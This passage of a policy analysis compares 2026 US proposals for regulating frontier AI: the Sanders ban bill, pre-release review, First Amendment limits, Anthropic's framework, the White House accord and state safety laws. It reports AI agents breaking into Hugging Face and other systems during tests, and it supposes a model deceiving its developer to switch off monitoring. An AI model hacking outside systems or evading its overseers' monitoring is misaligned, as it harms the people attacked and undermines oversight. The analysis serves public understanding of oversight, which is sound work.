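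Supporters can reply that AI companies use equally vague thresholds when they regulate themselves. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause work if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. The bill would give the government a say in deciding when a company has reached that point. This is a fair reply to companies that call any such threshold unworkable, but a law that carries prison terms needs a clearer threshold than a voluntary promise does.

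#### The pause and the licensing system after it

The pause would last until the new department was running and had issued safety rules and procedures for reviewing models. Developers would then need authorisation to develop or distribute an advanced model, and approval to deploy it. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

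New regulators take time to produce rules. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. If the new regulator took as long, the pause would last about two and a half years.

Delay usually suits a regulated industry, but under this bill it would keep the industry shut, so a president who opposed the pause would have good reason to staff the department quickly and issue weak rules. Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The bill's effect would depend heavily on who ran the department.

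Individuals who recklessly violated the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution and a permanent end to business. The richest developers might treat the FRONTIER Act's daily fines as a cost of doing business, but they could not treat dissolution that way.

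Some employees of frontier AI developers support the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, said the most likely result of the present path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A researcher in OpenAI's safety systems group also endorsed it. Their support does not show how widely their colleagues share their concern about superintelligence.

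The bill was still in committee in November, and the Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass. An American pause would also leave Chinese developers free to continue, so the bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls. The public is more favourable to a slowdown than Congress has been. AP reported that 64% of Americans in a September AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast, though that is a much weaker position than supporting prison terms or a permanent ban.

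Crowell & Moring, relying on news reports, said on 18 November that Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat and a co-sponsor, intended to introduce his own bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. It would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place. It would also make it a crime for employees to deploy an unauthorised system or disable its technical safeguards. Casar says that his and Sanders' bill also targets recursive self-improvement, but Khanna's would focus on that ability and its prohibition would be temporary.

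### Whether the Constitution allows approval before release

A law that requires developers to get the government's permission before releasing a model invites a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts call a government ban on speech before publication a prior restraint, and they presume it unconstitutional. A developer would argue that its model is a form of speech and that the NSA or the new department was acting as a censor.

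Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect most of that argument to fail. Both work at organisations concerned with AI risks, and they consider approval rules sound policy. Their analysis draws on *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a 1990s case about an encryption program called Snuffle. Daniel Bernstein had written it as an academic project, and the government required him to get a licence before publishing it. A federal court agreed with him that his software was speech. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit distinguished source code, which people write and read, from object code, which only instructs a machine.

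Mark and Scher treat a model's weights as something machines use rather than something people read. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers discuss them with one another, but engineers don't read the trillions of numbers in a weights file to learn each other's ideas. However, *Bernstein* does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has not settled how far software counts as speech.

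The difficulty is that the model produces language. Mark and Scher accept that the First Amendment probably protects text people create with a model, and that listeners have rights as well as speakers. An order that kept a model off the market would deprive its users of a tool for speaking. A developer could add that a model's weights and the words they produce, unlike a building's structure and decoration, cannot be separated.

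Mark and Scher answer that courts would probably treat an approval system as an administrative restraint, which the government may impose if it provides enough procedural protection. The Supreme Court described such protections in 1965 in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a cinema manager's challenge to the state's film censors. Under the ruling, the censors had to act within a short, fixed period and go to court themselves to justify a ban, and that court had to decide promptly.

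Judges may not apply the film cases to AI models, but the comparison helps identify weak points in the bills. The American AI Security Act gives the government a fixed 30 or 60 days for its review, and the developer may release the model if the government misses the deadline. This is easier to defend than the pause in the Sanders bill, which has no fixed end. Even under the American AI Security Act, a developer that disputed the NSA's recommendations would need quick access to a judge. Reviewing whether a model can write working attack code is also further from censorship than reviewing the political views in its output.

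A ban on research would have to meet a much stricter legal test. If officials used a ban on superintelligence to stop scientists from publishing a new training method, Mark and Scher's reasoning suggests that a court would treat it as a classic prior restraint. The government would then have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The Atomic Energy Act has long kept nuclear research secret, but courts have rarely decided whether such secrecy is constitutional.

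The Sanders bill is also open to a constitutional challenge for vagueness. A criminal law must give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, and courts can strike down one that does not. A defendant facing up to 20 years in prison would argue that nobody can know when a model exceeds human performance "across most domains". The department could reduce the problem by publishing exact tests and thresholds before prosecutors brought any case.

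A statute would at least remove the objection that defeated Truman's seizure of the steel mills, which was that Congress had not authorized it. Mark and Scher consider administrative procedure the largest remaining obstacle to approval rules. An agency normally publishes a draft rule, collects comments and answers them before issuing a final version, a process that can take more than a year. New models are released so quickly that the abilities a rule describes might be ordinary by the time it takes effect. Congress could write the first tests into the statute and allow faster temporary updates, but developers and the public would then have less chance to correct mistakes.

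### What government reviewers could miss

The sponsors of mandatory review proposals disagree about where to find qualified reviewers. Gottheimer chose the NSA, Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department in their 2025 bill, and Senator Mark Warner would give NIST the lead. Congress has never formally authorised NIST's AI testing centre, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted in June.

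Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He is right about clearances, since a tester needs classified knowledge to tell whether a model has reproduced a secret weapon design. But the NSA specialises in codes and computer networks, and the bill would also have it judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The NSA would have to borrow biologists and chemists, perhaps from the Energy Department's national laboratories, and get their answers within the same 30 days.

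More staff would not solve the whole problem. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that more powerful models were harder to oversee because the reasons for their behavior were getting harder to understand. A tester can show that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability once, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the ability is absent, because someone with a better method might later succeed.

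Government approval could give false assurance. Suppose that ten of every 100 models are dangerous and that government reviewers catch eight of those ten. They clear the other 92 models, two of which are dangerous. Suppose also that a bank's own security team would have caught nine of the ten and accepted 91 models, including one dangerous one. If the bank dismisses its team because the government has approved a model, its risk roughly doubles, from one in 91 to two in 92. If it keeps the team as a second check, its risk falls well below one in 91.

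Supporters can accept this and still want the review, because most users have no security team and would otherwise rely on the developer's word. Gottheimer's main point is that someone in government should examine these models before the public gets them. The example suggests that officials should publish what they tested and avoid calling a model safe. They should also disclose when a developer has released a model only because the review ran out of time, since customers could otherwise assume the government had approved it.

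### Harm inside the laboratory

The summer's break-ins happened during tests, when no customer was using the models, and they extended beyond Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents entered four other public services, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic's models reached the internet from test environments run by outside evaluators. Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company after a badly configured test gave it internet access.

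The American AI Security Act would probably not have prevented any of this, because it ties the review to release, as the executive order does. Mandatory review could add to the danger, because examiners measure hacking ability by having models hack, which is how the summer's accidents began. The NSA would need to run its tests on computers with no internet connection, and developers would need to do the same when preparing a model for review.

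Congress could require the review earlier, for example before a company gives agents access to its internal network. This would cover more of the danger, but officials would have to examine many experimental versions that developers would soon discard. The Sanders bill would go further by having the new department monitor frontier systems at every stage. This would address laboratory accidents most directly, but it would require far more inspectors than a review of finished products.

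The American AI Security Act is easier to defend as a protection against misuse, because releasing a model extends access from the company's staff to anyone who wants to attack a hospital or a power grid. Gottheimer has proposed a separate Stop Rogue AI Act for accidents involving agents. According to Crowell & Moring, it would direct NIST to write standards for using agents securely, with several layers of protection. These standards could help careful companies avoid another badly configured test, but careless ones could ignore them unless Congress made them compulsory.

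## What the developers propose and what they signed with the White House

Anthropic published a plan for federal regulation on 10 June 2026, two days before the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using the company's newest models. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes that the largest developers test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results, use outside evaluators and answer to a government agency. By early November the company had turned the plan into a draft bill and shared it privately with members of Congress.

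The framework would cover a developer that trains models using more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and has either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. It would therefore cover a well-funded laboratory with no customers, which the FRONTIER Act leaves in its lowest tier. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic suggests that a capability test may make sense later, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train.

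Developers would have to assess four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a safety framework, a system card with each materially more capable model, and a risk report every six months. The risk report would also cover models that a company uses only internally, if they are substantially riskier than the ones it sells.

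Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would need at least one independent evaluator with access to its most capable models and its unredacted risk report. The evaluator would publish a review, including any disagreement with the developer about how dangerous the models are. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, an independent verification organisation (IVO) would send its findings to the developer and the government.

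Anthropic expects some companies to shop around for a lenient evaluator. It suggests that the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, and that a common industry fund could pay the evaluators. These measures would remove most of the pressure on an evaluator to please its client, but Anthropic offers them only as options.

### The draft bill and the federal judge

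Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to test models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. Evaluators would register with the department and have 72 hours to report any "imminent enumerated risk" they found. The June framework gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

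The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

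An evaluator who discovers that a model already on sale gives reliable instructions for making a pathogen has three days to tell Commerce, and the model stays available until a judge rules. The wait could be short if the evidence is clear, because federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours. If the evidence is uncertain, the model stays on sale while lawyers argue the case. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend the model first and hold a hearing afterwards.

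The June framework considered broader powers. Under one option, an agency could act against a developer that had not completed its reports, had used an unqualified evaluator, or had given the evaluator too little time or access. The agency could seek fines or bar further deployments until the developer corrected the problem. Under the draft, as Baker Botts describes it, none of these failures would be enough to block a model. The draft also does not make automated research, one of the framework's four risks, a ground for a halt.

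Anthropic's dispute with the Commerce Department in June may explain the narrower approach. Under the draft, the department would have had to persuade a judge that the Fable 5 jailbreak created a near-term risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The department would have struggled to do so, given Anthropic's evidence that smaller models could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had lost two products at 90 minutes' notice, so it had good reason to want a judge involved. It also had a commercial reason to make the legal test very hard to meet.

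### Where the three companies agree

By mid-July, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had also published plans. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that they and Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed on most of the outline. All three want independent testing of frontier models before release and a single body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judges too dangerous. They would limit the rules to the most powerful models and want the United States to take the lead.

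The proposals differ in how much power they would give the government. Amodei wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that can block a release outright. An aircraft maker cannot deliver a new type of airliner until the FAA has certified the design, so the comparison implies licensing. Anthropic's later draft bill would give the government much less power, since a developer could release a model unless the Commerce Department persuaded a judge to stop it.

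The agreement on a single body therefore leaves open the hardest question, which is who should run it. A president could use a government-run body against a company he dislikes, and the members of an industry-run body may keep the standards low.

OpenAI published a separate blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, the week Altman met congressional leaders, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). On 9 September, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company called for mandatory national rules, as Reuters reported.

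### Do the large developers want rules that suit them?

Regulatory capture happens when regulated companies shape the rules for their own benefit. Large developers could benefit from rules too expensive for smaller rivals to follow, or from rules too mild to change much. Anthropic's proposals are detailed enough to check for both. The last two rows of the table describe its draft bill, and the other rows describe its June framework.

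| | Anthropic's proposals | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Size of company | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending | No size test for basic duties; an IVO only above $5 billion in revenue and from $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Developer's deadline to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
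| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Reportable without any injury |
| Retaliation against whistleblowers | Prohibited | No rule |
| State laws | Overrides some laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | Permanent block |
| Who can halt a model | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The commerce secretary |

The thresholds give little support to the charge that Anthropic wants to burden small competitors. A start-up that earned $300 million a year and spent $700 million on research would have no duties under Anthropic's framework, however much compute it used. The FRONTIER Act would require the same start-up to publish a report with each new model and to report incidents once it began a training run above 10^26 operations.

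Anthropic would also put more large companies under outside evaluation than the FRONTIER Act would. Corvane, the invented developer with $3 billion in revenue and $8 billion in AI spending over three years, would need an evaluator under Anthropic's framework but no IVO under the House bill. The larger companies would therefore be asking for rules that burden themselves and their closest rivals. This weighs strongly against the claim that they want to keep newcomers out, though exempting small firms leaves a dangerous model from a small developer without oversight.

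Some of the proposals could still help Anthropic commercially. Its framework would create channels for developers to report rivals who copy their models through distillation. This would protect Anthropic's product whoever the rival is, and also national security when the rival is a hostile state. A power to restrict models after release would also burden Anthropic less than a company that publishes its weights, because Anthropic can change or withdraw a model on its own servers.

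There is more evidence that developers prefer mild rules. Anthropic wrote in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that the law, SB 53, formalises practices that "responsible labs already voluntarily follow". CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared state and international rules in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that the modest state proposals that mirrored industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed to gain support. Lawmakers may have copied the practices because they were sensible, or because companies would not fight them.

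Anthropic answers that a law stops companies from quietly abandoning their commitments when competition gets harder. That is a real benefit, even if the law adds nothing on the first day. But a rule drawn from current practice is likely to miss dangers that the industry has not yet learned to handle. For example, the framework's definition of loss of control covers only events that injure someone, so it would have excluded both OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's own break-ins. A company might have had to report such an event under another heading, for example if a model deceived its developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. The definition follows California's law, and Anthropic wrote it before either company had disclosed its break-ins. Congress should still drop the injury condition, because these are the accidents officials most need to hear about before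 somebody gets hurt.

Anthropic's position on state law is harder to explain as self-interest. In June it urged Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law, Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) called the block on state rules the most consequential provision of the first House draft. Anthropic would accept a federal law that overrides state laws only if it matched the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework, and only on the subjects it covered. Under its proposal, complying with the federal law would not protect a developer from lawsuits under other state laws.

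The draft bill arguably fails that test. It would override some state laws while giving the federal government less power to stop a model than the framework considered. Anthropic's draft makes stopping a model harder than any other bill that would let officials do so, including the FRONTIER Act and the American AI Security Act. The charge of regulatory capture is strongest on this point. But the draft would protect smaller developers and future competitors, as well as Anthropic, from a vindictive president. Congress could keep the judge's role and lower the harm threshold, or let Commerce suspend a model for a few days while the court considers the case. The June framework mentions provisional measures of this kind.

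Large developers and their executives have also funded opposing political campaigns, which suggests that the developers do not all want the same law. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to fund Leading the Future, a political committee that prefers light national rules to a patchwork of state laws. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Both sides can spend far more on influencing Congress than the government spends on its own AI testing centre.

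### What the White House accord contains

On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed a one-page document on safety controls. Some reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and others the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* gives the full title, which includes both names.

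Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train frontier models. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, although his company has an agreement with the government to test its models. Leaders of Amazon, AMD and Palantir also attended without signing.

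ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company commits to four layers of "controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
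- an internal team that checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended";
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The accord's first layer covers training, so on paper it applies to the kind of accident that happened inside laboratories over the summer. A review tied to a model's release would miss such accidents.

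The third layer is weaker than it sounds because an auditor who asks whether controls operate as intended is checking them against the company's own intentions. A developer that planned to scan its agents' network traffic once a day, and did so, would pass even though an agent could break into another company and leave within an hour. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a testing method. None of the four layers includes a report to the government or the public.

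The signatories promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could make the audits more demanding. These meetings carry a legal risk because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), plaintiffs have already sued over developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, an idea Amodei had promoted in an essay that month. Congress could reduce the risk with a narrow exemption for safety standards, but a broad one might also let the companies agree on prices or release dates.

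The accord has no direct legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but a company that ignored it would face no fine and could still release its models. The Federal Trade Commission may be able to enforce it indirectly, because it can act against companies that deceive their customers and has punished firms for breaking public promises about privacy. A developer that advertised an independent audit and never held one could face a similar case. A case against a developer that held a superficial audit would be harder to bring, because the accord does not define a good one.

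The text says that "over time, it may make sense" to turn the four steps into law. OpenAI had called for mandatory rules 20 days earlier, and Anthropic had been asking for them since June, so both signed something weaker than they had proposed. A voluntary document may have been the most they could get Meta, xAI and the president to sign that week, so signing it does not prove that they were insincere. But opponents of a statute can now cite the document to argue that the problem is already being dealt with.

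### What has happened since

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Crowell & Moring lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission among the force's leaders. His role would make it easier for the administration to start an enforcement case if it wanted one.

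The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what role the government should play. Counting from the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. At its first meeting, in mid-October, the force adopted a charter and commissioned the president's council of science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. Clayton said afterwards, without describing the protocol, that the group had set out "a protocol and path" for carrying out the accord, as quoted in RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

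The first dates came on 3 December, when officials met the six signatories. Reuters listed what the companies agreed to, citing a White House statement:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
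| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These steps are in an awkward order. Auditors could start work a month before the minimum standards exist, and a board committee could meet to review compliance on the day the standards take effect. The first meetings will probably show whether a company has appointed the right people but reveal little about whether its controls can contain a capable agent. The auditors' first full reports will be more informative, if the companies publish them.

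The dates are still an improvement on the signed text, which has none. From January, journalists and members of Congress can ask each company for its auditor's name and the date its committee met, and a company that has neither will have broken a specific promise to the White House.

### The case for self-regulation

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supports the accord. Juan Londoño, a policy scholar there, described it as a path toward a self-regulation standard and "in many ways a positive step", but said it left questions unanswered (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

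Speed is the clearest advantage of a voluntary system. The companies should have auditors in place three months after signing, whereas Congress has spent far longer on bills that will expire in January. Developers also know their own systems better than any agency does, and they can change a control in an afternoon when a new model behaves unexpectedly, while an agency might need a year to change a rule. A voluntary system avoids most of the constitutional problems with requiring approval before release. It also gives a president no new power to punish a company, which is a considerable advantage after the Fable ban.

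Self-regulation has worked in at least one dangerous industry. American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. It inspects and grades plants, and chief executives see how their plants compare. The utilities took part because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. Frontier developers are in a similar position. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, members of Congress responded with bills that would also bind OpenAI's competitors.

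But the nuclear institute had the backing of a regulator. Its inspectors had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then pressed the owner to change its management, and senior executives left. No federal body can close a laboratory whose board ignores the accord's auditors.

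Earlier voluntary promises offer little reassurance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all signed safety commitments that Biden brokered in July 2023, and all three have since disclosed that their models broke into other organisations. Those commitments mostly covered testing and security before release, so the accord's attention to training is progress. But the accord still depends on each company being willing to delay a profitable model when its own auditor objects. Microsoft did not sign, so the accord does not commit it even to appoint an auditor.

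## State safety laws, federal override and the votes in Congress

The only American statutes written specifically for frontier developers are state laws. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one. People who otherwise support federal rules disagree about whether Congress should override these state laws.

All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They impose their heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The laws also share much of their wording. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" and said the legislature had agreed to changes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).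 Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that the amended act follows California's SB 53 so closely that the two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports.

### What the three laws require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. With each new model, they must publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk. About every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any risks they have found in their internal use of their models. Smaller frontier developers must publish a shorter report with each model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

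| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025; amendments 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Filing on the company's owners | No | Yes | Yes |
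| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No section on it | Yes |
| Largest fine per violation | $1 million | $3 million for a repeat | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat |

The 72-hour deadline differs markedly from California's law, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee the law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that this office receives developers' safety reports, which would have gone to the attorney general under the original act. The office can also write rules, which could eventually require more of developers than the text of the law does.

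The fines are tiny for the largest developers. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic was earning $65 billion a year, which is about $1 million every eight minutes. In California and Illinois, the fines for safety violations also apply only to large developers, so a company with $400 million in revenue that concealed a critical incident would break the law in both states without risking a fine. None of the three laws lets an official delay or withdraw a model because it is dangerous.

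California and Illinois forbid retaliation against employees who report a serious danger, but only if their job includes assessing or managing critical incidents. An engineer on another team who reported a danger that broke no law would not get this protection. The list of sections in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes none on whistleblowers.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor checks each year whether a large developer has met its framework and disclosure duties, and describes any material deviations. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Like the annual audit in the FRONTIER Act, this audit tests whether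 a company keeps the commitments it has set for itself, not whether those commitments are adequate.

Illinois auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but the frontier AI field is still developing them. Bullock notes that the Illinois law gives no agency explicit power to set these standards, so in practice the auditors and the companies that pay them may do so. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* gives a more hopeful view, because the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build expertise.

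California added laws on AI auditors in September 2026. Two bills from 2025 show what legislators had in mind. As introduced, AB 1405 would have created a public register where auditors enrolled and people could report auditors' misconduct, and SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models. On outside assessors, SB 53 requires only that a developer describe how it uses them.

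### From a moratorium to a permanent block

Federal law can override state law, which lawyers call preemption. A federal "floor" sets a minimum standard and lets states keep stricter rules, while a "ceiling" overrides those stricter rules. Congress first considered a ceiling with almost no federal requirements. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Supporters in the Senate offered to shorten it to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

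Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. On 8 December 2025 he wrote that there must be "only One Rulebook" for the country to keep its lead in AI. The executive order he signed that week created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list state laws it considered onerous, according to National Law Review's *Executive Overreach or Innovation Savior* (2025). States with listed laws would lose some federal broadband money unless they agreed not to enforce them. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules, and White House advisers to draft a law for Congress.

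An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so each law stays in force until a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. The task force needs a legal ground for every suit, and National Law Review doubts that it has a good one, citing *Gonzales v. Oregon*. In that case, the Supreme Court stopped the Justice Department from using a federal drug law to ban assisted suicide in Oregon, where state law allowed it, because Congress had not clearly given the department that power. Congress has not given the department power over state AI laws either.

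The threat to broadband funding could work without a lawsuit if it frightened legislators. But the Supreme Court requires conditions on federal grants to relate to the grant's purpose, and the link between rural broadband and AI safety reports is weak. The threat did not stop New York, which completed its law three months after the order, or Illinois, which enacted one in July.

The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws through an act of Congress, which is the legally sound way to do it. For three years, it would have barred states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It would not have applied to general laws, such as those on fraud, or to rules on how companies offer or use a model after deployment. According to a document from Representative Trahan's office, reported by Roll Call, the draft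 would "federalize" the three frontier laws and displace a California law on disclosing training data.

Bullock expects courts to go much further. The draft defined development to include training, fine-tuning and safety decisions before release, and judges tend to look at what a state law does rather than how it is labeled. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law reserved for the federal government. By the same reasoning, a state rule for chatbots that a company could obey only by retraining its model might count as a rule on development. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have displaced a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. Laws in Idaho and elsewhere that protect children from harmful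 chatbots would also have been at risk.

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, made the block permanent, and Trahan's November revision would turn it into a floor.

### One incident under a floor and a ceiling

Suppose Corvane, the invented developer with about $1 billion in annual revenue, loses control of a model in 2027. The model injures a worker before staff shut it down, after which nobody is in danger. Corvane learns all this at noon on 1 March. The table shows its deadlines under the state laws alone, and with each federal deadline treated as a ceiling and as a floor.

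| Rules in force | Reports due by noon on 4 March | Reports due by 16 March |
|---|---|---|
| State laws alone | New York, Illinois | California |
| June draft's 15 days, as a ceiling | None | Federal |
| The same 15 days, as a floor | New York, Illinois | California, federal |
| FRONTIER Act's 72 hours, as a ceiling | Federal | None |
| The same 72 hours, as a floor | Federal, New York, Illinois | California |

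As a federal ceiling, the June draft would have let Corvane wait 12 days longer before telling any government. The FRONTIER Act would not delay reporting, because its deadline matches those of the strictest states. But Illinois could later require a report within a day, instead of 72 hours, only if the federal law were a floor.

The definitions of reportable incidents matter as well as the deadlines. If Corvane's model had instead deceived its developer in order to switch off monitoring, in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk, the state laws would have required a report even if nobody was hurt. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft left deception out of its list of incidents, so as a ceiling on state requirements it would have removed that duty. But the state laws count a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. The federal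 bills drop that condition, so officials would learn more about accidents like the summer's break-ins.

Corvane could comply with a floor with little extra work, because California and Illinois require nearly the same facts in an incident report: the date, why the event qualifies, and a short description. California may also let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead of its own. Illinois must accept an equivalent federal system in place of its whole act if that system includes outside audits. In either state, a developer that chose the federal rule and then broke it would violate state law too.

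### The case for one national rule

Incident reports are easy to handle because a company can send the same facts to four offices. Rules that change the model itself are harder because a developer normally trains one model for the whole country. If New York and Texas required conflicting safety tests before release, a developer would struggle to satisfy both. The strictest state would then in effect regulate everyone. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the three existing laws already amount to a national standard in practice, although voters in the other 47 states had no say in them.

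States accept this reasoning within their own borders. SB 53 voids city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and the Illinois law also prevents cities there from regulating it. A legislator who voted for either law cannot easily claim that more local control is always better.

Federal agencies also have far more capacity than state agencies. Bullock doubts that a financial regulator in New York can supervise software companies on the other side of the country as closely as the Commerce Department could. He argues that serious regulation of AI may become necessary within a few years, that only the federal government could carry it out, and that an agency cannot acquire the expertise in a few months. On this view, Congress should start building the agency now, even if its first rules add little to California's.

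The argument is good on capacity, but it does not require a ceiling on state laws, because Congress could fund a capable federal regulator and leave those laws alone. The usual complaint about 50 different rulebooks is also weak for now, because only three states have frontier laws and they mostly copied one another. It would be stronger if more states acted and their rules diverged. Virginia, for example, has ordered a study of independent verification organisations like those in the federal bills.

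### Why the June draft could have been worse than no bill

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the override a "generational mistake" that would turn the floor set by states into a federal ceiling, Roll Call reported. His group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state against overriding state laws. Bullock thought the draft contained the best federal framework anyone had introduced, but he also judged it "net-negative" as written.

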